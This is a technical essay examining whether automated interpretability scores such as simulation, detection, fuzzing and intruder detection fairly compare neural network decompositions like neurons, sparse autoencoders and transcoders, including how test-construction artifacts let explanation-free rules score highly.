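# Do automated interpretability scores compare decomposition methods fairly?

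## Decompositions and the scores used to compare them

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Researchers study the network's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes an input. A large language model computes many thousands of activations for every token (a word or a piece of a word), and most have no obvious meaning when examined individually. Researchers therefore rewrite the activations as a combination of separate units, hoping that each unit will represent something a person can name, such as legal terms or text in French. A method for doing this is called a decomposition. There are several such methods, and researchers rank them with automated scores because nobody can inspect millions of units by hand.

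### Activations and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector and then works on that vector in a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention sublayer, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. Neither overwrites the vector; each adds its output to it. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write the update for one token in layer $l$ as

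$$x_{\text{mid}}^{(l)} = x_{\text{pre}}^{(l)} + \text{attention output}, \qquad x_{\text{pre}}^{(l+1)} = x_{\text{mid}}^{(l)} + \text{MLP}^{(l)}\big(x_{\text{mid}}^{(l)}\big).$$

The running sum is called the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel that carries information between all the layers but does no processing of its own. They also point out that its coordinates have no special status. Rotating the whole space, and every matrix that interacts with it to match, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. So there is little reason to expect any single coordinate to mean something.

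MLP neurons are more promising, because each neuron applies its own nonlinear function to a single number. But neurons are often polysemantic, meaning that one neuron is active in several unrelated contexts. A common hypothesis about the cause is superposition, which Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, took as their starting point. On this hypothesis the model represents more features than it has dimensions, by giving each feature a direction and letting the directions overlap. The overlap does little harm as long as few features are present at once. An activation vector is then

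$$x = \sum_j a_j g_j,$$

where the $g_j$ are unknown feature directions and most of the coefficients $a_j$ are zero. Decomposing the activation means recovering the $g_j$ from many examples of $x$.

### The rival units

Neurons take the least work to obtain, since they are already part of the model. Principal component analysis (PCA) is the classical statistical alternative. It finds perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most. It can find no more directions than the activations have dimensions, so if the superposition hypothesis is right, PCA cannot give every feature its own component. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a widely used suite of tests, includes PCA as a baseline and treats each component as a learned unit. PCA reconstructs activations perfectly, but nearly every component is active on every token.

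A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns a dictionary of directions. Its encoder turns an activation $x$ into a long list of coefficients $f(x)$, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from them:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Each entry of $f(x)$ is a latent, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the latent's direction. The function $\sigma$ sets most entries to zero. Training minimises

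$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\, \mathcal{S}(f(x)),$$

in which the first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises using many latents. The constant $\lambda$ sets the exchange rate between the two.

Disputes about scores often involve three numbers that describe a dictionary. Width is the number of latents, and L0 is the average number of latents active on one token. A latent's firing rate is the share of tokens, or of text passages, on which it is active. Counted over tokens, the firing rates of all latents add up to L0, so the average firing rate is L0 divided by width. With 32,768 latents and an L0 of 32, the average latent is active on one token in 1,024. Quadrupling the width at the same L0 lowers the average to one in 4,096. Firing rates are much higher when counted by passage. A latent active on one token in 1,024 would be active in about 12% of 128-token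 passages if its activations were independent across tokens.

The main SAE variants differ in how they enforce sparsity, or in what they ask of the dictionary:

- ReLU SAEs, the original kind, set negative values to zero and penalise the sum of the latents' activations, which has the side effect of shrinking them.
- TopK SAEs keep the $k$ largest latents on each token and zero the rest.
- BatchTopK SAEs keep the $n \times k$ largest activations across a batch of $n$ tokens, so that one token can use more latents than another.
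- JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate threshold for each latent and zero any activation below it.
- Matryoshka SAEs train nested dictionaries together, so that the first few latents must reconstruct the activation alone, then a larger group containing them, and so on up to full width.

The Matryoshka design addresses a problem with large dictionaries. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) explain in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* that a large dictionary can use fewer active latents by splitting a general concept such as punctuation into separate latents for commas, periods and question marks. It can also keep a general latent that fails to fire on some of the cases it should cover, which is called feature absorption. In one of their small dictionaries, a latent fired on female-coded words, including the name "Lily". In a larger dictionary, a specialised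 latent fired on "Lily" and the general one no longer did. This arguably makes the dictionary as a whole worse, even though the "Lily" latent is easy to describe.

Sparsity is also hard to equalise. Researchers can set L0 directly with TopK and BatchTopK, but with a JumpReLU SAE they have to adjust the sparsity penalty by trial and error to reach a given L0. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, note that the original evaluation of JumpReLU used the closest matches available, which meant comparing SAEs with significantly different sparsity.

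A transcoder has the same architecture as an SAE, but it is trained to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input. Its reconstruction term is $\|\text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\|_2^2$, where $\text{TC}(x)$ is the transcoder's prediction. Transcoder latents are meant to describe steps in the computation, whereas SAE latents describe what is present in an activation. A skip transcoder adds a linear connection from input to output, which accounts for the part of the MLP's behaviour that doesn't need latents.

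### Why researchers rely on proxies

Nobody has a list of the features a model really uses, so researchers can't judge a decomposition by comparing its units with those features. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, gives this as the reason benchmarking SAEs is harder than most evaluation in machine learning. Researchers can measure reconstruction error and L0 directly, but these are poor substitutes for that comparison. Karvonen and colleagues note that an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per token could in theory reconstruct everything perfectly and explain nothing, since it could store a separate latent for each activation.

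Features are known in some artificial settings. For the synthetic model in *SynthSAEBench* (2026), the designers chose 16,384 feature directions in a 768-dimensional space, but the model contains no language. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) used a more realistic model in *Sparse Transformer*. They trained a five-layer language model on children's stories and allowed at most 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP to be active at a time. Every MLP output is therefore a sum of at most eight known vectors, and a good decomposition should find those vectors. A method that succeeds on such a model may still fail on an ordinary one.

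Explanation scores are one of the two main families of proxy for ordinary models. A language model, the explainer, reads passages on which a unit is active and writes a short description. A scorer model then uses the description to predict the unit's activity on other passages. In simulation, the scorer predicts the activation of each token; in detection, it picks out the passages that activate the unit; and in fuzzing, it judges whether marked tokens fit the description. The decomposition's score is the average score of a sample of its units.

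Probing benchmarks instead start from a concept and don't use explanations. The researcher takes labelled texts, such as biographies sorted by profession, and finds the $k$ units whose average activation differs most between texts with the label and texts without it. A simple linear classifier then predicts the label from those $k$ units alone. High accuracy at $k=1$ suggests that the decomposition has a single unit for the concept.

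These scores have shaped what researchers use. Cunningham and colleagues compared the simulation scores of SAE latents with those of raw coordinates, random directions, principal components and independent components (another classical method), and presented the SAE's higher average as evidence of a more interpretable decomposition. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, drew a practical conclusion. On Pythia-160M, a small open language model, with 32,768 latents of which 32 were active at a time, they got these results:

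| | SAE | Transcoder | Skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing (%) | 74.6 | 85.4 | 86.4 |
| Detection (%) | 70.2 | 78.7 | 80.9 |
| Increase in model loss (%) | 1.10 | 1.23 | 0.73 |

The last row gives the damage to the model's predictions when the decomposition replaces the original activations. Paulo and colleagues advised researchers to move from SAEs on MLP outputs to transcoders, preferably with the skip connection. Both the explanation scores and the damage measurements support the skip transcoder over the SAE. The plain transcoder damaged the model's predictions slightly more than the SAE did in this setting, so only the explanation scores support it.

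Stepan Shabalin, a co-author of that comparison, has since returned to neurons. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) write that the field moved from neurons to learned dictionaries largely in response to automated interpretability metrics. They also ask whether transcoders are necessary for tracing a model's computations.

### Method-dependence

Suppose decomposition A scores 0.85 on some test $T$ and decomposition B scores 0.80. The gap can come from three places. In a simplified, additive form,

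$$S_T(A)-S_T(B) = \underbrace{h(q_A)-h(q_B)}_{\text{quality}} + \underbrace{m_T(A)-m_T(B)}_{\text{method-dependence}} + \underbrace{\varepsilon_A-\varepsilon_B}_{\text{noise}}.$$

Here $q$ is the quality of a decomposition, and $h$ is an increasing function that converts quality into score. The term $m_T$ is the amount the test adds or subtracts because of how it handles units of that kind, and $\varepsilon$ is random error that averages zero. A comparison is method-dependent when $m_T(A) \neq m_T(B)$. Two decompositions of equal quality then get different scores on average.

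Scoring more units or repeating the run with new random seeds reduces noise but not method-dependence, which biases the comparison in the same direction every time. If that bias makes the ranking wrong, a larger sample only makes the wrong ranking look more certain. A setting that shifts both methods' scores equally doesn't affect their comparison within one study, but it can invalidate a comparison between two papers that chose the setting differently. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) raise this concern in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*.

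A dictionary's score can also depend on how its latents are averaged. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) reports fuzzing scores for its transcoders twice, once with every latent counted equally and once with latents weighted by how often they fire. A dictionary with thousands of interpretable latents that rarely fire and a few hard-to-interpret ones that fire often would score higher on the unweighted average than on the weighted one.

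It is hard to separate method-dependence from quality. Suppose A scores 0.05 higher than B, but A's latents fire less often, and the gap falls to 0.01 when the researcher compares only latents with similar firing rates. Rare latents may be easier to score, in which case 0.04 of the gap was method-dependence. But A's latents may be rarer because they are more specific, which is what the researcher wanted, and in that case the matching removed a real advantage. To decide between these explanations, the researcher has to know whether changing the firing rate alone, with the unit's clarity held fixed, changes the score.

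A claim of "equal quality" also needs to say what quality means. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, separates four senses: whether a method recovers a known structure, whether descriptions of its units make discriminating predictions, whether an explanation identifies computations the model uses, and whether the units help with a task. A decomposition can do well on one of these and badly on another.

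### From "A scored higher" to "A is better"

Chanin lists five properties that a good proxy should have. It should rise with true quality where the truth is known, rise as an SAE trains, give the same result with a new random seed, separate different SAEs by more than its own jitter, and rank them the same way when interchangeable settings change. All five concern comparisons of one SAE with another. To rank an SAE against neurons or principal components one also needs some assurance that the test is fair to unlike things. The full inference from a higher score to a better decomposition takes six premises:

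1. The score reads the explanation, meaning that it depends on the content of the description. If a scorer could do as well with another unit's description, or with none, the number is about the test items. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found public test sets on which a rule that ignores the explanation beats the language-model scorers. The counterpart for probing is that a unit must represent the concept, and not merely correlate with it in the labelled texts.

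2. The test treats both methods alike. Someone has to decide when a neuron counts as active, what to do with negative values, and which passages to show. Cunningham and colleagues set negative activations to zero for the raw coordinates and random directions. Shabalin and Piotrowski instead split each neuron by sign into two units and keep only the strongest activations in the layer. Either choice is defensible, and they can give neurons different scores.

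3. The score stands well above a null baseline, the score that remains after a researcher removes or randomises the thing the test is supposed to measure. Coin-flipping is often too low a bar. If A scores 0.85, B scores 0.80 and a dictionary trained on a network with random weights scores 0.79, most of both scores has nothing to do with what the network learned.

4. The score repeats when arbitrary choices change, such as the random seed or the sample of passages. This is reliability, and van der Ben and colleagues treat it as a precondition for asking whether a score measures interpretability at all.

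5. The score tracks real features. This is a matter of validity, and reliability does not supply it: as Chanin observes, an arbitrary function of the latents could repeat perfectly and measure the wrong thing.

6. The score tracks usefulness, for example in predicting a model's behaviour, changing it or removing a piece of knowledge. Karvonen and colleagues built SAEBench because the practical relevance of the usual proxies was unclear, and their evaluation then found that gains on those proxies do not reliably carry over to practical performance.

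Not every user needs all six premises. An engineer who wants a working classifier can do without the premise about real features, and a scientist who wants to know how the model computes may not care about usefulness. If a premise fails, A may still be better than B, but its higher score is weak evidence of that, or none.

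## How the explanation of a unit is scored

Explanation scores were first used for neurons, in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata et al., 2023). GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of every neuron in GPT-2 XL, then used each explanation to predict where the neuron would be active. Later researchers applied the same procedure to SAE latents and transcoders, mostly with prediction tasks that take less compute. These tasks test different things, although papers often report the results of all of them as "interpretability".

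### The explain-then-score loop

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) describes the four steps of the loop in Delphi, a widely used open-source library.

1. The researcher runs the model over a large body of text and records where each unit is active. Paulo and colleagues used 10 million tokens. In an SAE with 131,000 latents, trained on Google's Gemma 2 9B, about 15% of the latents never fired on that sample, so nobody could explain or score them.
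2. The explainer writes its description from 40 activating passages of 32 tokens each, with the active tokens marked and their strengths listed. A latent that responds to something further back in the text will probably get a poor explanation.
3. The researcher sets aside other passages as a test. Some activate the unit and some don't. An explanation that only listed words from the passages in step 2 would probably do badly on new ones.
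4. The scorer makes its predictions for the test passages, and the score says how well they match the recorded activations.

### Simulation

To score a simulation, the researcher pools the tokens of all the test passages and computes the Pearson correlation between the true activations $a_t$ and the scorer's predictions $\hat a_t$:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)(\hat a_t-\bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat a_t-\bar{\hat a})^2}}.$$

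If five tokens have true activations 0, 0, 8, 0, 2 and predictions 0, 0, 10, 0, 0, both lists have a mean of 2. The deviations from the mean are −2, −2, 6, −2, 0 for the true values and −2, −2, 8, −2, −2 for the predictions. The products of the paired deviations add up to 60, and the squared deviations add up to 48 for the true values and 80 for the predictions, so the correlation is $r = 60/\sqrt{48 \times 80} \approx 0.97$. This is only 0.03 below a perfect score, even though the prediction missed the weak activation on the last token completely. Predicting 1 instead of 10 for the third token would have given the same result, because correlation ignores scale.

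The correlation also depends on which other passages are in the pool. EleutherAI, the research group behind Delphi, gives the example of a latent that fires on "stop", but only after "don't" or "won't". Suppose the explanation is just "the word 'stop'", and the third token above is a "stop" of the right kind. Adding a five-token passage without the word, on which the true and predicted activations are all 0, leaves the correlation at 0.97. If the added passage instead contains a "stop" on which the latent does not fire, and the scorer predicts 10 for it, the correlation falls to 0.62. The explanation is equally wrong in both cases, but only the second passage exposes the error, and random passages rarely contain the word. EleutherAI therefore considers simulation biased towards recall (finding the tokens that activate the unit) at the expense of precision (excluding the tokens that don't).

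Most neurons scored poorly by this measure. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, reports that just over 1,000 of 307,200 neurons scored at least 0.8. A random sample of text contains few activations of any given neuron, so Bills and colleagues also scored explanations on a mixture of top-activating and random passages. Neurons in layer 10 still averaged only 0.147 on this mixture, according to Atkinson and Feucht's lecture notes, *Automated Interpretability* (2024).

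Bills and colleagues had a more demanding test as well, called ablation scoring. They replaced the neuron's activations with the predicted ones and looked at how much the model's output changed:

$$1-\frac{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{JSD}\big(m(x,\,n=s(x))\,\|\,m(x)\big)\big]}{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{JSD}\big(m(x,\,n=\mu)\,\|\,m(x)\big)\big]}.$$

Here $m(x)$ is the model's next-token predictions on text $x$, $s(x)$ is the simulated activations of neuron $n$, $\mu$ is the neuron's mean activation, and JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. A score of 1 means the substitution changes nothing, and 0 means it works no better than using the mean. The score takes a lot of computation, and Atkinson and Feucht report that the team mostly used correlation as a reasonable proxy.

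*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) questioned the proxy. It took the same GPT-4 explanations and checked whether each neuron fires on all the strings that fit its explanation and on no others. Even the most confident explanations had high error rates, and the neurons had little causal effect on the concepts they supposedly represented.

### Detection and fuzzing

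A latent is inactive on nearly every token, so simulating it is mostly a matter of predicting where it is active. Paulo and colleagues therefore treat an explanation as a classifier that separates activating passages from non-activating ones. They also wanted to reduce the cost of scoring. With Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer, they estimate that detection costs about $590 per 100,000 latents, compared with $3,600 for the cheapest form of simulation.

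For detection, EleutherAI's early tests used 50 activating passages and 20 random ones per latent, and corrected for the imbalance with balanced accuracy:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \tfrac12\left(\frac{\text{activating passages accepted}}{\text{all activating passages}}+\frac{\text{other passages rejected}}{\text{all other passages}}\right).$$

Guessing gives a score of 0.5. Other researchers use the same name for a different metric. Van der Ben and colleagues, for example, report the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen activating passage gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen non-activating one. With either metric, the scorer judges whole passages and doesn't have to find the token that activates the unit, so an explanation with the right topic but the wrong token can score well. The "stop" problem also remains as long as the non-activating passages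 are random.

In fuzzing, the scorer judges marked tokens, so the score depends on the token again. Versions of the test differ in where they put the wrong marks. EleutherAI's first version used only activating passages and put the wrong marks on inactive tokens within them. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing latents, describes a version that puts them on random tokens in non-activating passages. This is probably a much easier test, because the scorer can sometimes reject a passage by its topic alone. In EleutherAI's first version, the scorer failed badly at recognising the wrongly marked examples. Chen also found, in stored fuzzing tests, that the marks can reveal the answer.

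The same explanation can score very differently depending on the scoring method. Delphi's explanation of one latent was that it fires on verbs that link a subject to additional information. This scored 0.90 on fuzzing, since the latent fires on words like "is", but 0.43 on detection, since nearly every English passage contains such a verb. Another explanation, about web addresses with query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation, because the scorer could recognise a marked address but couldn't predict which parts of it activated the latent. Across 800 explanations, Paulo and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.75 between fuzzing and simulation, and 0.44 between detection and simulation.

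SAEBench uses a small detection test, which *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) sets out in detail. The explainer reads 15 passages with the active tokens marked. The scorer then reads 14 others without marks: 2 from the latent's strongest activations, 2 sampled in proportion to activation, and 10 random. The score is plain accuracy,

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{14}\sum_{m=1}^{14}\mathbf{1}[\hat y_m = y_m],$$

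where $y_m$ records whether passage $m$ activates the latent and $\hat y_m$ is the scorer's answer. If none of the random passages happens to activate the latent, a scorer that always answers "none" gets 10/14, or 0.71. So a SAEBench score of 0.75 and a balanced accuracy of 0.75 are very different results.

Paulo and colleagues also propose two scores in which no model has to give a yes-or-no answer. Surprisal scoring measures how much the explanation $z$ helps a language model predict a passage $x$, compared with a fixed, uninformative explanation $\tilde z$:

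$$v(x)=\log p(x\mid z)-\log p(x\mid \tilde z).$$

Embedding scoring uses a small model to turn the explanation and each passage into vectors, then measures their cosine similarity. For both embedding and surprisal scoring, the final score is the AUC for separating passages that activate the unit from those that don't. Both scores mostly reflect topic. People rated 81 explanations against the passages they were meant to describe. Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing, 0.60 with simulation and 0.59 with detection, but only 0.34 with surprisal and 0.32 with embedding.

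### Purity

For purity, the unit and the explanation swap roles. In detection, the explanation is the classifier and the recorded activations are the correct answers. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, instead have a language model rate how clearly each passage expresses the explained concept, and drop the borderline cases. They then treat the unit's activation as the classifier and compute its average precision:

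$$\text{AP}=\sum_j (R_j-R_{j-1})\,P_j,$$

where $P_j$ and $R_j$ are precision and recall when only passages above the $j$-th activation threshold count as positive. Suppose four passages, sorted from the strongest activation to the weakest, go: fits, doesn't fit, fits, doesn't fit. Precision is 1 at the first fitting passage and 2/3 at the second, and each adds half of the recall, so $\text{AP} = \tfrac12 \cdot 1 + \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac23 \approx 0.83$.

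Purity is low when the unit also fires strongly on things the explanation leaves out, as a polysemantic neuron does when the explanation names only one of its meanings. Simulation can miss this. Puri and colleagues found that, among existing explanations of units in Llama 3.1 8B, the 10% with the best simulation scores had lower purity than the average explanation. Purity values from differently built samples aren't comparable, because average precision (AP) depends on the mix of passages. A unit that ranks passages at random gets an AP roughly equal to the share of passages that fit the explanation.

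Puri and colleagues add two related scores, both equal to $|2\,\text{AUC}-1|$. Responsiveness measures how well the unit's activation separates natural passages that express the concept from those that don't. Clarity does the same with passages that a language model writes from the explanation. One unit responded to the idiom "under one's belt", but its explanation was "belt". Its responsiveness and purity were high, but text written about belts didn't activate it, so its clarity was low. The absolute value matters when comparing methods, because it lets a neuron that represents a concept by going strongly negative score as high as one that goes strongly positive.

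### Scores based on interventions

All the scores so far, apart from ablation scoring, concern the text that activates a unit. Some units are easier to explain by their effect on what the model writes next. Paulo and colleagues found a latent whose activation makes Gemma 2 9B produce words related to reputation. Its detection score was only 0.6, since no simple property of the input predicts when it fires.

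Their intervention score is meant for such cases. They increase the latent's activation while the model writes, and then measure how much more likely another model finds the explanation $z$ after reading the altered text $i$ than after reading an ordinary continuation $g$:

$$S=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathbb{E}_{i\sim G_I(x)}\log p(z\mid i)-\mathbb{E}_{g\sim G(x)}\log p(z\mid g)\Big].$$

$G(x)$ is the distribution of the model's ordinary continuations of prompt $x$, and $G_I(x)$ is the distribution under the intervention. A strong enough intervention makes almost any latent look interpretable, because the model repeats the same few words. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare latents only at equal intervention strength, measured by how much the intervention changes the model's output probabilities.

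In one late layer, latents with low fuzzing scores had slightly higher intervention scores on average. The fuzzing score is for an explanation written from input passages, and the intervention score is for one written from changes in the model's output. So a latent can get a low fuzzing score because its explanation was based on inputs when its effect on the output would have explained it better.

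The faithfulness score in *FADE* is similar. Puri and colleagues multiply the unit's activation by various factors and use a language model to check what share of the resulting continuations express the concept. The score is $\max(R_{\max}-R_0,\,0)/(1-R_0)$, where $R_0$ is the share when the unit is set to zero and $R_{\max}$ is the highest share under any factor. Because the score only counts increases, it misses units that suppress a concept.

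### Unit, explainer and scorer

A reported score depends on the unit $u$, on the explanation $E(u)$ that the explainer wrote, and on the scorer $J$:

$$\text{score}(u)=S\big(u,\,E(u),\,J\big).$$

Only the first of these is what a comparison of decompositions is supposed to be about. Paulo and colleagues varied the other two for latents of the same SAE, with these median scores:

| Explainer | Scorer | Fuzzing | Detection | Simulation |
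|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Llama 70B | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| Llama 8B | Llama 70B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| Llama 70B | Llama 8B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Llama 70B | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Llama 70B | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.33 |

Using the small Llama in either role lowered the fuzzing score by 0.06 and the detection score by 0.04. Replacing the SAE with one an eighth as wide lowered them by 0.03 and 0.04. So a reader who saw only the final scores couldn't tell whether a lower score came from a narrower SAE or a weaker explainer.

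The explanation affects the scores of single latents even more, although the latents themselves do not change. For one latent of the same SAE, Delphi's explanation from a broad sample of passages was vague, about prepositions and possession, and scored 0.54 on detection. Its explanation from the strongest activations alone identified the latent as being about food, often leftovers, and scored 0.89. For another latent, an explanation based on the strongest activations scored lower (0.74) than one based on the whole range (0.93).

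*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that the language model doing the judging limits every score of this kind, but expects the ranking of SAEs to be more robust than the absolute scores. That is plausible when the dictionaries are similar, because a weak explainer then lowers all the scores by about the same amount. But if one dictionary's latents are harder to put into words, a weak explainer would lower that dictionary's scores more, and a better explainer could change the ranking.

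### Do the units set a ceiling?

Differences in score would mostly reflect the units if explainers were already about as good as they could be. Parkhamchuk and Payne have the most direct evidence on whether they are. They read Delphi's explanations for 50 latents of a Gemma 2 2B SAE and judged 19 of them faulty. Seven were too broad or too narrow, seven described the input when the latent was about the model's output, three were hard to read and two were factually wrong. They then built an agent, a language model that could test its hypotheses on new text and steer Gemma, and asked human interpretability researchers to explain the same latents with similar tools. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the automated explanations and scored all the explanations, including the human ones.

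The headline result is 58% for the human experts, 82% for the agent and 84% for Delphi. But the 58% is the experts' detection score alone, while the other two figures are averages over three scores. The full results for the 27 latents are:

| Explanations by | Detection (%) | Fuzzing (%) | Embedding (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 58.0 | 58.9 | 85.9 | 67.6 |
| Agent | 80.9 | 76.5 | 87.5 | 81.6 |
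| Delphi | 85.1 | 78.8 | 87.5 | 83.8 |

The experts still come last, 16 points behind Delphi on the average and 27 points behind on detection.

Parkhamchuk and Payne read this as weak evidence that the units themselves limit the scores. On this view, many latents have no clean one-sentence meaning, so the best score that any explanation $z$ can reach, $\max_z S(u,z,J)$, is not much higher than the scores existing methods already get.

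The experts' low scores don't show that the automated methods had reached the maximum score, because the experts could have fallen well short whether or not a higher score was possible. The agent and Delphi scored similarly, but they used the same language model, and the agent's style moved closer to Delphi's as its designers revised the instructions, because that style scored well. A simple script that tried several explanation strategies and kept the highest-scoring result beat both, which is stronger evidence that they hadn't reached the maximum. Part of the script's lead may be luck, since keeping the best of several noisy scores inflates the result.

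The individual cases suggest that the scorer is the problem instead. For one latent, Delphi's explanation was the phrase "so far", and it scored 97.5% on detection. The expert's explanation also covered "thus far" and the "to" in "to date", and it scored 59%. The unit and the scorer were the same, and the expert's version is arguably more complete. For another latent, the expert's explanation scored 30.5%. An uninformative explanation should score about 50%, so the scorer was probably applying the description backwards. On embedding scores, the experts came within two points of the automated methods, which suggests that they had identified the right topics but written descriptions that Haiku couldn't use as a rule.

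One result does favour a ceiling. The best of the three explanations averaged 91.6% for latents where a single token accounts for at least half of the total activation, and 76.7% for latents where no token accounts for a tenth. The second group is harder, whoever explains it. But each group had only five latents, and a latent that fires on many different tokens is also harder to describe in a sentence and harder for a scorer to recognise.

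Human explanations don't always score worse than those of language models. In Paulo and colleagues' tests on 100 latents, human explanations matched the models' on fuzzing and detection and beat them on simulation, with a median of 0.36 against 0.30 for Claude. OpenAI also found that GPT-4's explanations of neurons were worse than those of humans. Parkhamchuk and Payne's experts were writing to a standard that included edge cases and effects on the model's output, which detection and fuzzing don't reward.

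### Scoring without an explanation

One way to avoid these problems is to drop the explanation. In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) call a latent interpretable if a person who has seen examples can tell activating passages from non-activating ones, even if no one can describe the pattern. They propose two tests.

In intruder detection, the judge receives five passages. Four activate the latent at a similar strength, because they come from the same tenth (decile) of its activation range. The fifth activates other latents but not this one. The judge has to pick the odd one out, which it would do 20% of the time by guessing. The score is its average accuracy over the ten deciles.

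Example embedding needs no judge. A small model turns the passages into vectors, and the researcher checks whether a new activating passage $q^+$ lies closer to other activating passages $e_i^+$ than to non-activating ones $e_i^-$:

$$\Delta^+=\frac1N\left(\sum_i \cos(q^+,e_i^+)-\sum_i\cos(q^+,e_i^-)\right).$$

A matching quantity $\Delta^-$ does the same for a non-activating passage, and the final score is again an AUC.

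Paulo and Belrose did the intruder task themselves for 105 latents of SAEs trained on SmolLM2 135M, a small open model. They picked the intruder 64% of the time on average, and 78% in the strongest decile. About a third of the latents scored above 80%. Claude Sonnet 3.5's scores had a rank correlation of 0.83 with theirs. The earlier paper's correlation of 0.69 between fuzzing and human ratings isn't directly comparable, because the humans there rated explanations, which is a different task from the scorer's.

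A fairer comparison measures all the automated scores against the same human intruder results. The correlations were 0.78 for example embedding, 0.77 for fuzzing, 0.75 for intruder detection by a language model and 0.48 for detection. With 105 latents, a correlation of 0.75 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.65 to 0.82, so the first three are indistinguishable. Fuzzing, which needs an explanation, therefore agreed with the humans about as well as example embedding and intruder detection, which don't. The case for scoring without an explanation looked stronger in an earlier preprint, Paulo and Belrose (2025), which reported correlations of 0.84 for intruder detection and 0.69 for fuzzing on 56 latents.

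In the preprint, the correlation for example embedding was only 0.48. It rose after Paulo and Belrose took a new embedding model and fine-tuned it on transcoder latents that scored above 0.7 on both fuzzing and detection. Without fine-tuning, the new model reached only 0.42. Although the fine-tuned model doesn't use explanations when it scores a latent, Paulo and Belrose used explanation scores to choose its training data.

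Dropping the explanation removes the explainer, its prompt, and the wording and length of what it writes. A latent no longer loses points when its pattern is recognisable but hard to name. The score still depends on the judge, and Llama 3.1 8B found the intruder only 27% of the time, barely better than guessing. It also depends on the text and passages the researcher chooses. The passages still have marks on the active tokens in the four real examples and on random tokens in the intruder, so a judge could notice that one passage has its marks in odd places without understanding what the other four have in common.

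Intruder detection can also give high scores to units with several meanings. Suppose a latent fires equally often on two unrelated topics, and a judge recognises both perfectly. Half of the time, the four real examples split three to one, which leaves two odd passages, and the judge has to guess between them. The rest of the time, the examples split evenly or all share a topic, and the intruder is obvious. The expected accuracy is $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12+\tfrac12\cdot 1=75\%$, which is above the human average for real latents. A purity test would reveal the second topic if the explanation named only the first.

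Intruder detection is therefore most useful alongside the explanation scores. If method A scores higher than method B on fuzzing but not on intruder detection, its advantage may come from latents that are easier to describe. If A scores higher on both, the explainer is a less likely cause, though the choice of passages and the marks could still favour A in both tests.

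## Points a scorer can earn without reading the explanation

The first premise is that a score depends on the content of the explanation. Chen tested this on several public test sets by running simple rules that ignore both the explanation and the text of the passages. These rules, which Chen calls explanation-free, use only the way the test was put together: where a token sits in its passage, which tokens carry marks, or which passages come first in the file. If one of them scores as well as a language model, a high score on that test is poor evidence that the explanation is right.

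### Crops and marks in fuzzing tests

Neuronpedia stores past fuzzing runs with each passage's text, its activations and the scorer's verdict. Chen picked 500 random latents from an SAE trained on GPT-2 small and took the 1,001 runs stored for them. Gemini 2.0 Flash or Llama 3.1 70B was the scorer in nearly all of these runs. A run typically has 20 passages that activate the latent and 5 that don't. The scorer should accept a passage if the marked tokens fit the explanation.

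The software crops each activating passage to 17 tokens around the latent's strongest activation, so the peak falls on the ninth token, the centre, in 91.3% of them. It then marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the peak, which nearly always includes the centre. A non-activating passage has no peak, so the software marks random positions instead. But it resets its random number generator to the same seed each time, so it marks the same positions in every non-activating passage, and these almost never include the centre.

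A rule that accepts a passage whenever its centre token is marked reaches a balanced accuracy of 0.979. The language-model scorers averaged 0.838 on the same items (0.864 for Gemini and 0.812 for Llama).

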